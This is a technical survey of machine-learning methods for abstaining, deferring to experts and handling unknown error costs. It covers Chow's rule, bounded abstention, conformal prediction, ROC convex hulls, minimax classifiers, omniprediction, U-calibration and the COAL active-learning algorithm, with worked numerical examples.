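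In an early experiment from 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv had a neural network abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a 2% top-5 error rate at 60% coverage, which means that the network labelled 60% of the photographs, and for 2% of those the true label was not among its five highest-scoring labels.

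Comparisons at low coverage can hide differences between methods, because high-confidence cases are easy to find with most methods. *AbstainGNN* (2026), which classifies graphs, measures error at nine coverage levels, and for this reason six of them are between 70% and 95%.

### Why a confidence threshold can fail

Chow's rule is optimal if the classifier has the true posterior probabilities. A trained model only has estimates of them, and the inputs it is least confident about may not be the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

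Suppose a simple model diagnoses a disease from a blood reading between 0 and 10. It predicts "ill" above 5, and its confidence grows with the distance from 5. The prediction is nearly always right for readings up to 8, but higher readings usually come from contaminated samples, and half of those patients are healthy. The model should abstain above 8. A confidence threshold can't do this, because a reading of 9 is as far from 5 as a reading of 1. To abstain at 9, the model would also have to abstain on everything between 1 and 9. Common recalibration methods such as Platt scaling and isotonic regression don't help, because they never map a higher score to a lower probability.

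In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri found that abstaining whenever a predictor's confidence falls below a threshold is usually suboptimal unless the predictor is already the best possible classifier. In some simple cases, no threshold gives the desired result. They proposed training a predictor, which chooses the label, together with a rejector, which decides whether to give it. In the blood-test example, a rejector could learn the rule "abstain above 8" directly. Mao (2025) reports in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* that their algorithms beat confidence thresholds in experiments.

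### Training a classifier to abstain

Mozannar and Sontag proposed a simpler design in 2020, which adds "abstain" to the list of n labels. The classifier scores all n + 1 options and picks the one with the highest score. Its loss is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong label and d for abstaining.

Like accuracy, this loss moves in jumps, so engineers minimise a surrogate loss instead, a smoother function chosen so that minimising it also reduces the loss they care about. For abstention, the cross-entropy surrogate is

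−ln q(y) − (1 − d) · ln q(abstain)

where q is the probability that the model gives to each of the n + 1 options and y is the true label. For a given input, the average of this loss is smallest when q(i) = P(i | x) / (2 − d) for each real label and q(abstain) = (1 − d) / (2 − d). "Abstain" therefore wins when 1 − d is larger than every posterior, which is Chow's rule. For the posteriors 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 with d = 0.3, the ideal model gives the labels 0.32, 0.18 and 0.09, and gives "abstain" 0.41.

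Real training doesn't reach this ideal, so theorists prove consistency guarantees, which relate success on the surrogate to success on the true loss. Bayes-consistency means that minimising the surrogate also minimises the true loss, if the model can represent any function. Realizable consistency applies to a restricted family of models, and means that if some model in the family has zero loss, minimising the surrogate will find such a model.

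A third guarantee, the H-consistency bound, also applies to the family of models in use, H, and is useful before training has converged. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves that if a model's cross-entropy surrogate loss is within t of its minimum, its abstention loss is within √(2(2 − d)t) of its minimum, apart from terms that reflect the limits of the family. With d = 0.3 and t = 0.01, the bound is about 0.18, which is loose because a model that always abstains has a total loss of only 0.3.

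The same paper analyses a two-stage method, which trains an ordinary classifier, freezes it and then trains only the abstention score. This suits organisations that already have a model and can't afford to retrain it. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. The table compares the two-stage method with the better of two earlier surrogates on each dataset.

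| Dataset | Loss if the classifier always abstains (d) | Better earlier surrogate | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 3.62% | 3.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15% | 10.40% | 9.54% |
| SVHN | 3% | 1.61% | 0.93% |

Mao and colleagues set d close to the lowest error rate achievable on each dataset. A much smaller value would have made the classifier abstain on almost every image, and a much larger one on almost none. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it bases d on the difficulty of the images rather than on anyone's view of how bad a mistake is. The consistency guarantees hold for whatever d the designer enters, even if it is wrong.

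### Deferring to experts

Abstaining usually means that someone else has to decide. The deferral loss makes this explicit by giving each available expert j, who may be a person or a larger model, a cost c_j(x, y) that depends on the case:

- a correct label from the classifier costs 0
- a wrong label from the classifier costs 1
- deferring to expert j costs c_j(x, y)

The classifier should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose its top label again has a posterior of 0.55, so predicting that label has an expected loss of 0.45. One expert is right on 80% of such cases and charges a fee worth 0.1, which gives an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30. Another is right on 95% and charges 0.3, which gives 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35. The classifier should defer to the first expert, although the second is more accurate. As Mao notes, plain abstention is the special case with one expert whose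 cost is constant.

The experts' costs can vary, but this formula assigns a cost of 1 to every mistake the classifier itself makes, so a false "gorilla" tag counts the same as any other error. A two-stage version includes the trained classifier as one of the experts, so the classifier's mistakes can have different costs too.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) proved guarantees for new surrogates for both versions and tested them on the same three image collections and on Tiny ImageNet. In every test, an expert's cost was 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, with no fee. Of the two simulated experts, one was always right on the first 30% of classes, the other on the next 30%, and both were wrong on everything else. The table compares the single-stage method with the more accurate of two earlier methods.

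| Dataset | Accuracy, earlier method | Accuracy, new method | Coverage, earlier method | Coverage, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.98% | 92.21% | 66.6% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.93% | 65.39% | 49.2% | 34.4% |
| SVHN | 95.91% | 96.08% | 64.7% | 27.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.89% | 51.13% | 45.6% | 21.7% |

The accuracy of the whole system, including the experts' answers, rose by less than half a percentage point, while the share of cases sent to experts rose by 15 to 38 points. This is reasonable when experts are free, but a fee of about 0.5% of the cost of an error would cancel the new method's advantage on SVHN, and a fee of about 3% would cancel it on CIFAR-100. A classifier trained with the fee in its loss would presumably defer less often, but someone would have to specify the fee. The two-stage method improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points over its own baseline.

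### Capping abstention instead of pricing it

For all of these methods, the user must specify the cost of abstaining relative to the cost of an error before training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that specifying this cost correctly is not straightforward and that this hinders practical use. The usual alternative is bounded abstention, in which the user sets a minimum coverage and the algorithm minimises errors subject to that limit.

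A cap on abstentions is the natural choice when the constraint is capacity. A hospital may not know what an abstention costs but know exactly how many scans its radiologists can reread in a day. Shekhar and colleagues make this point about medical diagnosis, where the bottleneck is the speed of the human expert.

Under mild conditions, though, the best capped classifier also follows Chow's rule for some abstention cost d. Suppose a two-class classifier may abstain on 20% of cases, and the least certain 20% are those whose larger posterior is below 0.65. It abstains on exactly those cases, as it would if abstaining cost 0.35. If next month's cases are harder and the least certain 20% are those whose larger posterior is below 0.55, the same cap implies a cost of 0.45. The classifier now labels cases it would have abstained on a month earlier, even though the value of the errors and of the radiologists'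 time hasn't changed.

Shekhar and colleagues also design algorithms that, during training, ask people to label cases near the abstention thresholds. The answers reduce uncertainty about labels but not about costs.

Caps on abstention also work for forecasts of quantities. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (2026) tested three such methods at several coverage levels. On the "chlorine" dataset, the best method had an average loss of 0.0046 at 90% coverage and 0.0034 at 70%. The baseline's loss stayed at about 0.010 at every level, so its abstentions removed no more error than random abstentions would have.

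### Separate caps for each class

When one class is rare, a classifier with a single cap on abstentions may abstain mostly on that class, which is often the more important one. BA2, which Guan and colleagues propose for unequal and unknown error costs, therefore sets separate caps on the shares of true positives and true negatives that the classifier may reject.

BA2 works on the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives falsely flagged as the decision threshold moves. It starts with a threshold at each end of the curve, so it abstains on nearly everything, then moves both inwards in small steps until both caps on abstention are met. It aims for a large area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the classifier separates the classes and doesn't depend on error costs.

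The first experiment used four public datasets with between 155 and 4,177 cases. The baseline was an earlier method, BA, which has one overall cap and needs the ratio of the two error costs. With that ratio set to one, BA did poorly on rare positives. On the abalone dataset, where 8% of cases are positive, BA with a cap of 30% rejected 73% of the positives and caught only 26% of the rest. BA2, with both caps at 30%, rejected 28% and caught 83% of the rest.

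Most of that gap comes from assuming that both errors cost the same. When Guan and colleagues set a false negative to cost twice as much as a false positive, BA with a 10% cap performed almost the same on abalone as BA2 with two 10% caps. Both had an AUC of 0.866, and BA caught 77.8% of labelled positives, compared with 78.2% for BA2.

The second experiment compared BA2 with a method that minimises total cost, using 1,000 randomly drawn sets of costs for each of three cost models on four datasets. When abstaining always cost 1, BA2 had the lower total cost in 591 to 782 of the 1,000 draws. But the experimenters took BA2's caps from the rejection rates that the cost-minimising method had chosen, which gave BA2 indirect access to the costs it was supposed to work without.

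*MOBA* (Guan, 2019) returns a set of classifiers instead of one. It keeps the two caps and minimises the false positive and false negative rates as separate goals. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 20 random pairs of thresholds, then combines and alters them over 100 generations. It favours a pair if every other pair with a lower rate of one error has a higher rate of the other. The user chooses from the final 20 pairs, and can choose again without retraining if the costs change.

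Guan tested MOBA on nine public datasets with between 155 and 1,473 cases. The test again compared it with a cost-minimising baseline on 1,000 random sets of costs in each of four cost models. MOBA had the lower cost more often than the baseline did in 34 of the 36 combinations of dataset and cost model. Some margins were narrow, and on one dataset the two methods tied on most sets of costs under all four cost models. Guan again took the caps from the baseline and used the known costs to pick the final classifier from the 20. In a comparison without costs, MOBA gave a better balance between performance and abstention than BA with equal error costs.

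These methods spare the user from writing down a cost ratio, but their output still implies one. If the probabilities are calibrated and a classifier abstains between thresholds t₁ and t₂, it behaves as though

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t₂) / t₁

Thresholds of 0.05 and 0.70, for example, imply that a false negative is six times as bad as a false positive. Whoever sets BA2's caps also chooses such a ratio, but isn't shown what it is. On German credit data, raising the cap for negatives from 10% to 30%, with the cap for positives kept at 10%, increased the share of labelled positives classified correctly from 72% to 99% but lowered the AUC from 0.735 to 0.695. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lend to a bad customer than to refuse a good one.

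Choosing from MOBA's set by a standard metric has the same effect. The most accurate classifier is the best one only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. Guan defines AUC as the average of the two classes' accuracy rates, so choosing by AUC gives each error on the rarer class more weight. On a dataset with 333 positives and 1,140 negatives, a false negative counts about 3.4 times as much as a false positive if the classifier rejects both classes at the same rate. That ratio comes from the class sizes, not from how much harm each error does. A user who looks through all 20 trade-offs can at least see what each choice gives up.

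### A benchmark with conformal prediction

In the July 2026 benchmark *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal assume the costs are known and look for a more reliable way to decide when to abstain. Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single label. It uses a separate sample of labelled cases to set the cut-off for including a label, so that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as new cases come from the same source as the sample.

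That 90% is an average over all cases, so the sets can often omit the true label for cases in a rare class. (Conformal researchers call this percentage "coverage", which is different from the share of cases a classifier labels.) A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction sets a separate cut-off for each class. The benchmark ran both methods on 15 two-class datasets with seven kinds of classifier, for 3,150 runs. For the rarer class, the standard sets contained the true label only 30.5% of the time on average, against 92.2% for the Mondrian sets. On data about truck air-pressure systems, where failures make up 1.7% of cases, the figures were 0.8% and 89.8%.

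If the set contains exactly one label, the system predicts that label. If it contains both labels or neither, the system sends the case to a human reviewer. The Mondrian method sent 38.3% of cases to review on average, so its coverage, the share of cases it predicted itself, was 61.7%. A "cost-controlled" version sent 71.9% of cases to review.

Singh and colleagues set the cost of a false positive to 1, a false negative to 10 and a review to 0.5. They report a mean cost per case of 0.313 for the cost-controlled method, against 0.510 for the cost-based threshold of 1/11 without abstention and 0.682 for a threshold of 0.5. These savings are doubtful. The paper's summary table gives the cost-based threshold a mean cost of 0.340, although the review cost should not affect a method that never abstains. The table also gives the cost-controlled method a mean cost of 0.021, which can't include reviews,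 since reviewing 71.9% of cases at 0.5 each adds 0.36. Including them brings the total to 0.38, which is worse than the 0.340 for never abstaining.

The same problem occurs with the truck data. The paper reports that sending 34.1% of cases to technicians cut the expected cost by 65.3% compared with the cost-based threshold. At 0.5 each, the reviews alone would cost 0.17 per case, as much as labelling every truck healthy.

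The paper also calculates a break-even price, the most a review can cost for deferring to be worthwhile. This price rises from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a false negative goes from 5 to 50. When a false negative costs 50 and the probabilities are correct, the better label has an expected loss of at most 0.98, so no review could be worth 4.35. Either the threshold baseline used very poor probabilities or the calculation contains an error. The benchmark also left out a fairer baseline, Chow's rule with unequal costs, which here means abstaining when the probability is between 0.05 and 0.5.

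The evidence that separate cut-offs protect rare classes is much stronger than the evidence that they save money. The reviewers were simulated, and the savings persisted only while their error rate stayed below 18%. The ten-to-one cost ratio was also assumed, and the main comparison applied it to all 15 datasets, which cover subjects as different as malignant breast lesions and whether a bank's customer will open a deposit account.

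## Predictors built for many possible loss functions

A hospital that screens breast lesions and a bank that sells deposit accounts need not have the same cost ratio, and the engineers who train a classifier may not know either one. They could model the unknown costs or, as the main alternative, leave costs out of training. The algorithm then learns only probabilities, and its users apply their own costs afterwards.

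### The argument for separating probabilities from costs

Data can help to answer the factual question of how likely a patient is to have a disease, but how bad it would be to miss the disease is a question of values. A model's developers have no special authority over that question. If they build a cost ratio into training, they settle it for every user, in a form that users can't easily inspect or change.

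In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) add a practical reason: a developer who trains for one loss function has to retrain for each new decision. The same prediction about an infectious disease might inform whether someone may go for a stroll or work in a nursing home, where a missed infection does far more harm. Future treatments may also bring risks that nobody can put into today's loss function.

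The mathematics supports this position when the probabilities are right, because a user with the true posterior can choose the action with the lowest expected cost under any cost matrix, and no other rule based on the same inputs does better. Software can make this choice automatically, so it uses any cost the user has stated.

But as Gopalan and colleagues point out, learning the true posterior from a finite sample is impossible in general. There are several lines of research on how much of the argument still holds when predictors are imperfect.

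### The ROC convex hull

Imperfect classifiers make different mistakes, so the best one depends on the costs. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give a method for keeping every classifier that might turn out to be best. It needs two numbers for each classifier: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of positives it catches, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of negatives it wrongly flags. The expected cost per case is

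P(positive) · (1 − TPR) · C_FN + P(negative) · FPR · C_FP

Suppose the two classes are equally common. Classifier A has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.6, and classifier B has rates of 0.3 and 0.9. A then costs 0.2 · C_FN + 0.05 · C_FP per case, and B costs 0.05 · C_FN + 0.15 · C_FP. B is cheaper once a false negative costs more than two thirds as much as a false positive. If the costs are very lopsided, giving every case the same label is cheaper than using either classifier:

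| Cost of a false negative, if a false positive costs 1 | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Label everything negative |
| 1/6 to 2/3 | A |
| 2/3 to 7 | B |
| Above 7 | Label everything positive |

On an ROC graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, the line from A to B has a slope of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Two classifiers cost the same when the slope of the line between them equals

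(C_FP · P(negative)) / (C_FN · P(positive))

The class sizes therefore matter as much as the costs. If negatives outnumber positives by five to one, B has the lower total cost only when a false negative costs more than 3.3 times as much as a false positive.

The convex hull is the upper boundary of the points, like a string stretched over them from "label everything negative" to "label everything positive". A third classifier with rates of 0.2 and 0.7 would lie below the line from A to B. Whatever the costs, A or B would have a lower expected cost, so the third classifier can be dropped. Provost and Fawcett prove that a hybrid system, which stores the classifiers on the hull and switches between them as the costs change, has the lowest expected cost of any available classifier, whatever the costs and class sizes. The hybrid can also choose between A and B at random. An even mix has rates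 of 0.2 and 0.75, which helps a user who must keep the false positive rate at or below 0.2.

A rough idea of the costs is often enough to choose a classifier. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, a missed case costs between $200 and $250, and negatives are five times as common as positives. The slope then lies between 0.2 and 0.5. If the available classifiers are A and B, B has the lower expected cost throughout that range, so learning the exact costs would not change the choice.

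In practice, the choice of classifier depends on costs. Provost and Fawcett cite a study in which Andrew Bradley compared six learning algorithms on six medical datasets. No algorithm was best at every trade-off between the two kinds of error on any of the datasets. In Provost and Fawcett's own study with Ron Kohavi, one algorithm was best at every trade-off on only one of ten public datasets.

The hybrid still needs a cost ratio when it is in use. If users can't state one, Provost and Fawcett suggest giving them a single control to turn one way when they see too many false alarms and the other way when the system flags too few cases. This works if errors are common and tolerable enough to learn from. The method also assumes that all errors of one type cost the same, and Provost and Fawcett define it for two classes only. It can be extended to more classes, but the number of dimensions in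 the graph grows with the square of the number of classes.

### Minimax classifiers

Sometimes nobody can supply a cost ratio even when the classifier is in use, for example because experts disagree or because the same classifier has to work in several places with different costs. Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, take a finite set of possible cost matrices and look for the classifier with the lowest worst-case total cost across the set.

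Suppose one expert sets the cost of a false positive at 6 and of a false negative at 2, while another sets them at 2 and 6. The table applies both sets of costs to A and B on 100 positives and 100 negatives.

| Classifier | Total cost, first expert | Total cost, second expert | Higher of the two | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 260 | 260 | 200 |
| B | 200 | 120 | 200 | 160 |
| B on a random 60% of cases, A on the rest | 176 | 176 | 176 | 176 |

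The minimax choice is the mixture, which costs 176 whichever expert is right.

Wang and Tang prove that in two-class problems with any number of cost matrices, the minimax classifier is either the best classifier for one matrix or the minimax classifier for some pair. The classifiers with the best trade-offs between false positives and false negatives can be ordered by false positive rate. If these trade-offs form a convex curve, which random mixing of classifiers can ensure, the total cost under each matrix falls to a minimum along the curve and then rises. The highest of these costs is therefore lowest either at one matrix's minimum or where one matrix's falling cost crosses another's rising cost. With 20 matrices, an algorithm has to solve 20 single-matrix problems and 190 pairs, then compare the results.

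Wang and Tang ran experiments on ten public datasets, using sets of 3, 5, 10 and 20 cost matrices with costs drawn at random between 0 and 10. They trained a simple model in three ways: once for each matrix, once for each matrix and each pair of matrices, and directly against the whole set. Including the pairs gave the lowest total cost on test data, or tied for the lowest, in all 40 combinations of dataset and set size. On the mushroom dataset with 20 matrices, the average total cost was 2,040 with pairs, 4,269 without them and 6,114 with direct training.

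Some of that advantage arises because the method with pairs chooses from a longer list of classifiers than the method without them. Direct training could match it in principle, so Wang and Tang attribute direct training's poor results to an ineffective training procedure. They did not test a classifier trained on the mean of the matrices, so the experiments don't show how much the protection reduces average performance.

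In the two-expert example, if the experts are equally likely to be right, averaging picks B, with a mean cost of 160. The minimax mixture raises the mean cost by 16 but lowers the worst case from 200 to 176, which may be worthwhile. But suppose new evidence makes the second expert 90% likely to be right. B's mean cost falls to 128, while the minimax rule doesn't use the evidence and still picks the mixture at 176, which is too cautious. A third expert who set the costs at 6 and 1,000 would have an even larger effect. Both costs are at least as high as the other experts' figures, so the other two opinions would no longer affect the result, and the classifier would label every case positive.

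Minimax makes more sense when there is no basis for assigning probabilities to the matrices, or when they describe different groups of people and a gain for one group doesn't make up for another's loss. If the costs at each place are known, though, a separate threshold for each place does better than any single compromise.

### Omniprediction

The ROC method chooses among classifiers that somebody has already trained. Omniprediction, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced, makes serving many losses the goal of training. Let L be a class of loss functions and H a class of competing models, such as all small decision trees. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for L and H, with error ε, if for every loss ℓ in L

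E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε

Here k_ℓ(p) is the action that would be best for loss ℓ if p were the true probability. For two classes with unequal costs, it predicts the positive class when p exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). A user who picks a loss after training therefore does almost as well as the best model in H for that loss. This also answers the objection that ordinary training allocates a model's limited capacity without regard to harm.

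Calibration alone does not achieve this. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, each case has two features between 0.1 and 1, and the probability that it is positive is x₁ / (x₁ + x₂). With equal costs, the best rule is to predict "positive" when x₁ is larger than x₂, so x₁ − x₂ is a natural score. The cases (0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.9) both score −0.2, but their true probabilities are 25% and 44%. If a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive, the probability threshold is one third, so only the second case should be labeled "positive". Recalibrating the score can't separate the two cases, because it gives equal scores equal probabilities.

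Gopalan and colleagues solve this problem with multicalibration, which requires probabilities to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. In their proof, they consider all the cases that receive the same probability. Multicalibration ensures that the output of any model in H is almost uncorrelated with the true label among these cases. If the loss is convex, such a model can then do little better than taking one fixed action for all of them, and k_ℓ already picks the best fixed action.

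This result covers convex losses that don't change too abruptly, including fixed but unequal costs for false positives and false negatives. If costs differ between, say, age groups, a developer can extend the result by adding those groups. It doesn't cover every non-convex loss, and it doesn't cover competitors that make yes-or-no decisions by applying a threshold to the outputs of models in H.

Later work needs less data and covers more losses. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) compares real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the predictor's own probabilities. For the simulated outcomes, k_ℓ is the best possible decision rule. If tests built from the losses and models can't distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones, k_ℓ must be nearly the best rule for the real outcomes too. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor,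 Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) shows that a weaker form of calibration, which is easier to achieve, is sufficient for this argument. Its guarantee covers all bounded losses of bounded variation, including every bounded convex loss and many that are not convex. The table shows how the required number of examples grows, ignoring constants, logarithms and the complexity of H.

| Method | Growth | At ε = 0.05 |
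|---|---|---|
| Training for one known loss | 1/ε² | 400 |
| The 2022 approach | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 trillion |
| Okoroafor and colleagues, fewest examples | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Okoroafor and colleagues, faster computation | up to 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |

Learning a predictor that works for every loss in the class therefore takes almost no more data than learning one for a single loss. The version that achieves this is slow because its running time grows with the number of models in H. The faster version uses a subroutine that finds the best-fitting model in a class related to H. It is still unknown whether one algorithm can be both fast and optimal in its use of data.

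Okoroafor and colleagues' predictors are also randomised, so two identical patients could get different probabilities. Noarov and Roth (2026) explain in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* why fixing the random choices in advance can fail. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, one always healthy and the other always ill. A predictor gives healthy patients a probability of illness of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for ill patients. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but if the random choice is fixed in advance for each type, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

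Noarov and Roth's algorithm uses the data on each input to narrow the range of probabilities it may choose from, which leaves little randomness to remove for inputs that appear often in the data. The resulting predictor is deterministic and needs about as few examples as the best randomised predictors.

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that moving an omnipredictor's probabilities towards the true ones preserves its guarantee. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) restricts the predictor to linear scores, which earlier near-optimal algorithms did not do.

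### U-calibration

Omniprediction usually assumes that training cases and future cases come from the same source. U-calibration drops that assumption but gives a weaker guarantee. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) imagine a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day to a user whose costs the forecaster doesn't know. The user's regret is how much more they lose by following the forecasts than by assuming every day that the chance of rain equals its overall frequency. U-calibration error is the highest regret under any bounded proper loss, where "proper" means that reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss. This covers every user with bounded costs, because choosing the best action for each forecast turns any user's costs into a proper loss.

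A predictor that does well on one loss function can still have high regret on others. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster who always announces either 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's average squared error is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 from always announcing 50%. But a user who loses 9 for each missed rainy day and 1 for each false alarm would do badly by following these forecasts. Over 100 days, the user would have 10 missed days and 10 false alarms, for a total loss of 100, while preparing for rain every day would lose only 50. If the forecaster had announced calibrated probabilities of 20% and 80%, the user would have prepared every day, because preparing has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of rain is above 10%.

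Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if utilities lie between −1 and 1, no user's regret exceeds four times the calibration error. Low regret for every user doesn't require full calibration, which is slow to achieve. Their algorithm keeps regret to the order of √T over T days, which for 10,000 days is an average of about 0.01 per day, ignoring constants. Its forecast is the running average of past outcomes plus random noise. Without the noise, if wet and dry days alternated, someone who prepares for rain only when the forecast is above 50% could be wrong every day after the first.

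For K classes, their bound grows as K√T. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (2024) lowered this to √(KT). With 1,000 classes and a million rounds, the new bound limits average regret per round to about 3%, again ignoring constants, whereas the older bound guaranteed nothing useful. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a single forecaster whose regret grows only as log T for smooth losses, such as squared error, and stays near √T for every other bounded proper loss.

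U-calibration's weakness is its benchmark. A photo app would have no regret by this standard if it assigned every image the same probability of showing a gorilla, as long as that probability matched the overall frequency of gorilla images.

### Where the separation breaks down

All these methods leave the user to decide how bad each error is, and the user relies most on the probabilities being accurate when one error is far worse than another. If a false "gorilla" tag is 1,000 times as bad as a missed one, an image should be tagged only when the tag is at least about 99.9% likely to be correct. Among 1,000 images that just meet this threshold, developers should expect one false tag if the stated probability is accurate and three if the true probability is 99.7%. A test on 1,000 images can barely distinguish the two, yet at 99.7% adding the tag does three times as much harm on average as leaving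 it off. The same difficulty arises with a language model that states its own confidence.

Omniprediction's guarantees don't remove the problem, because they assume bounded losses. To use a cost of 1,000, a developer has to divide every cost by 1,000, so an error of ε = 0.01 equals 10 in the original units. Never using the tag has a cost of at most 1 per image, so a predictor could satisfy the guarantee and still do worse than Google's ban. Reducing the error to 1 unit takes about 100 times as many examples, even at the best rate.

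With many classes, the amount of data needed becomes impractical. In *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) give an algorithm for k classes that needs on the order of k · (1/ε)^(k+1) examples. At ε = 0.1, that is about 30,000 for three classes and a trillion for ten, before constants. They note that exponential growth in k is unavoidable for any method that relies on full calibration, as theirs does. A different approach might avoid it, but no omnipredictor with such a guarantee is available for an app with thousands of labels. Developers can't solve this by checking each label separately, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that forecasts can be well calibrated for every class on its own and still cause high regret. Even with enough data, the cost matrix would be too large for anyone to fill in.

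These limits come from proofs. The omniprediction papers by Gopalan, Okoroafor, Hu, Noarov and their co-authors don't test a predictor on real data, so ordinary models might do much better than the bounds, or fail in ways the proofs' assumptions rule out.

The separation also assumes that a user is there to say how bad each error would be. A doctor can do this for a patient, but nobody is present when an app tags photographs overnight. If the app simply chose the most probable label, it would treat all errors as equally bad. Provost and Fawcett's control would not have helped Google in 2015, because the offensive tag was itself the feedback that revealed the problem.

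In such cases the developers have to supply the costs, which they may be unsure of. They can still train for accurate probabilities and then apply a distribution over cost matrices. If they can't learn anything more about the costs, they can replace that distribution with its mean matrix. The probabilities also help them work out which questions about costs are worth asking.

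## Algorithms that query an expert about costs

An active learning algorithm chooses which questions to ask while it learns. Most ask people for labels. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) presents COAL (Cost Overlapped Active Learning), which instead asks an expert how much it would cost to give a particular label to a particular case. COAL starts without a cost matrix and tries to ask as few questions as possible.

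### How COAL chooses its questions

COAL works with a large family of cost predictors, which are functions that estimate the cost of giving a case a certain label, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a new case arrives, COAL does the following:

1. For each label, it keeps every predictor that fits the past answers almost as well as the best one.
2. It finds the lowest and highest costs that the surviving predictors give for each label on the new case.
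3. It discards any label whose lowest plausible cost is above some other label's highest plausible cost, because that label can't be the cheapest.
4. If at least two labels remain, it queries the cost of each one whose range is wider than 1/√i, where i is the number of cases so far.

Suppose the hundredth case is a photo, and the surviving predictors give these invented ranges:

| Label | Lowest plausible cost | Highest plausible cost | Width |
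|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Gorilla | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

"Person" has a cost of at most 0.10 and "gorilla" at least 0.40, so COAL discards "gorilla". "Dog" might still have a lower cost than "person", so both remain. The query threshold is 1/√100 = 0.1, so COAL queries only the cost of "dog". It then refits its predictors to the answer and drops those that no longer fit. If the same ranges occurred at the four-hundredth case, the threshold would be 0.05 and COAL would query the costs of both labels.

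COAL doesn't ask about "gorilla", although that label has the widest range of possible costs. Under Russell's proposal, a very wide range is itself a reason to ask. COAL also requires that the answer could change which label it chooses, because otherwise the answer would have no value on that case.

The hard part is finding the ends of each range, because COAL has to search all the surviving predictors. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that it can do this by solving a series of ordinary regression problems, but the number of problems grows with the fifth power of the number of cases. Their experiments therefore used an approximation. To find a label's highest plausible cost, the program adds a fake answer of 1 and increases its weight until the predictor fits the real answers noticeably worse. The prediction at that point is the top of the range. The same procedure with a fake answer of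 0 gives the bottom.

### Cases inspected and costs queried

Ten cost queries about one scan take less work to answer than one query about each of ten scans, because the expert has to study each scan before answering. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore measure the expert's effort by both the number of cases on which COAL queries at least one cost and the total number of costs it queries.

Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to read a scan and ten seconds to state each cost. Querying all 20 costs on each of 1,000 scans would take about 139 hours. If COAL queries two costs per scan, the number of queries falls by 90%, but the work still takes 89 hours. To save much more time, the algorithm has to skip whole scans.

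### When the saving is large

COAL's guarantees depend on how often the two labels with the lowest costs have nearly equal costs. Without any assumption about this, COAL's expected cost still approaches the lowest achievable one as cases accumulate. But confusing cases may keep arising, and COAL has to query the expert about them, so the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of cases. At best, COAL then reduces the number of queries by a constant factor compared with passive learning, which receives every cost for every case.

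Under the strongest low-noise assumption, the lowest-cost label in every case costs less than any other label by at least a fixed gap τ. The number of queries then grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. A milder assumption allows smaller gaps but limits the share of cases with a gap below t to at most a constant times t^α. The table shows how much the bounds on queries grow when the number of cases rises from 10,000 to a million.

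| Assumption | Growth in the bound on queries |
|---|---|
| None (worst case) | 100 times |
| Small gaps are rare, α = 1 | About 25 times |
| Small gaps are rare, α = 2 | About 12 times |
| Every gap is at least τ | About 2 times |

These savings also require that the surviving predictors soon agree on the cheapest label for most cases.

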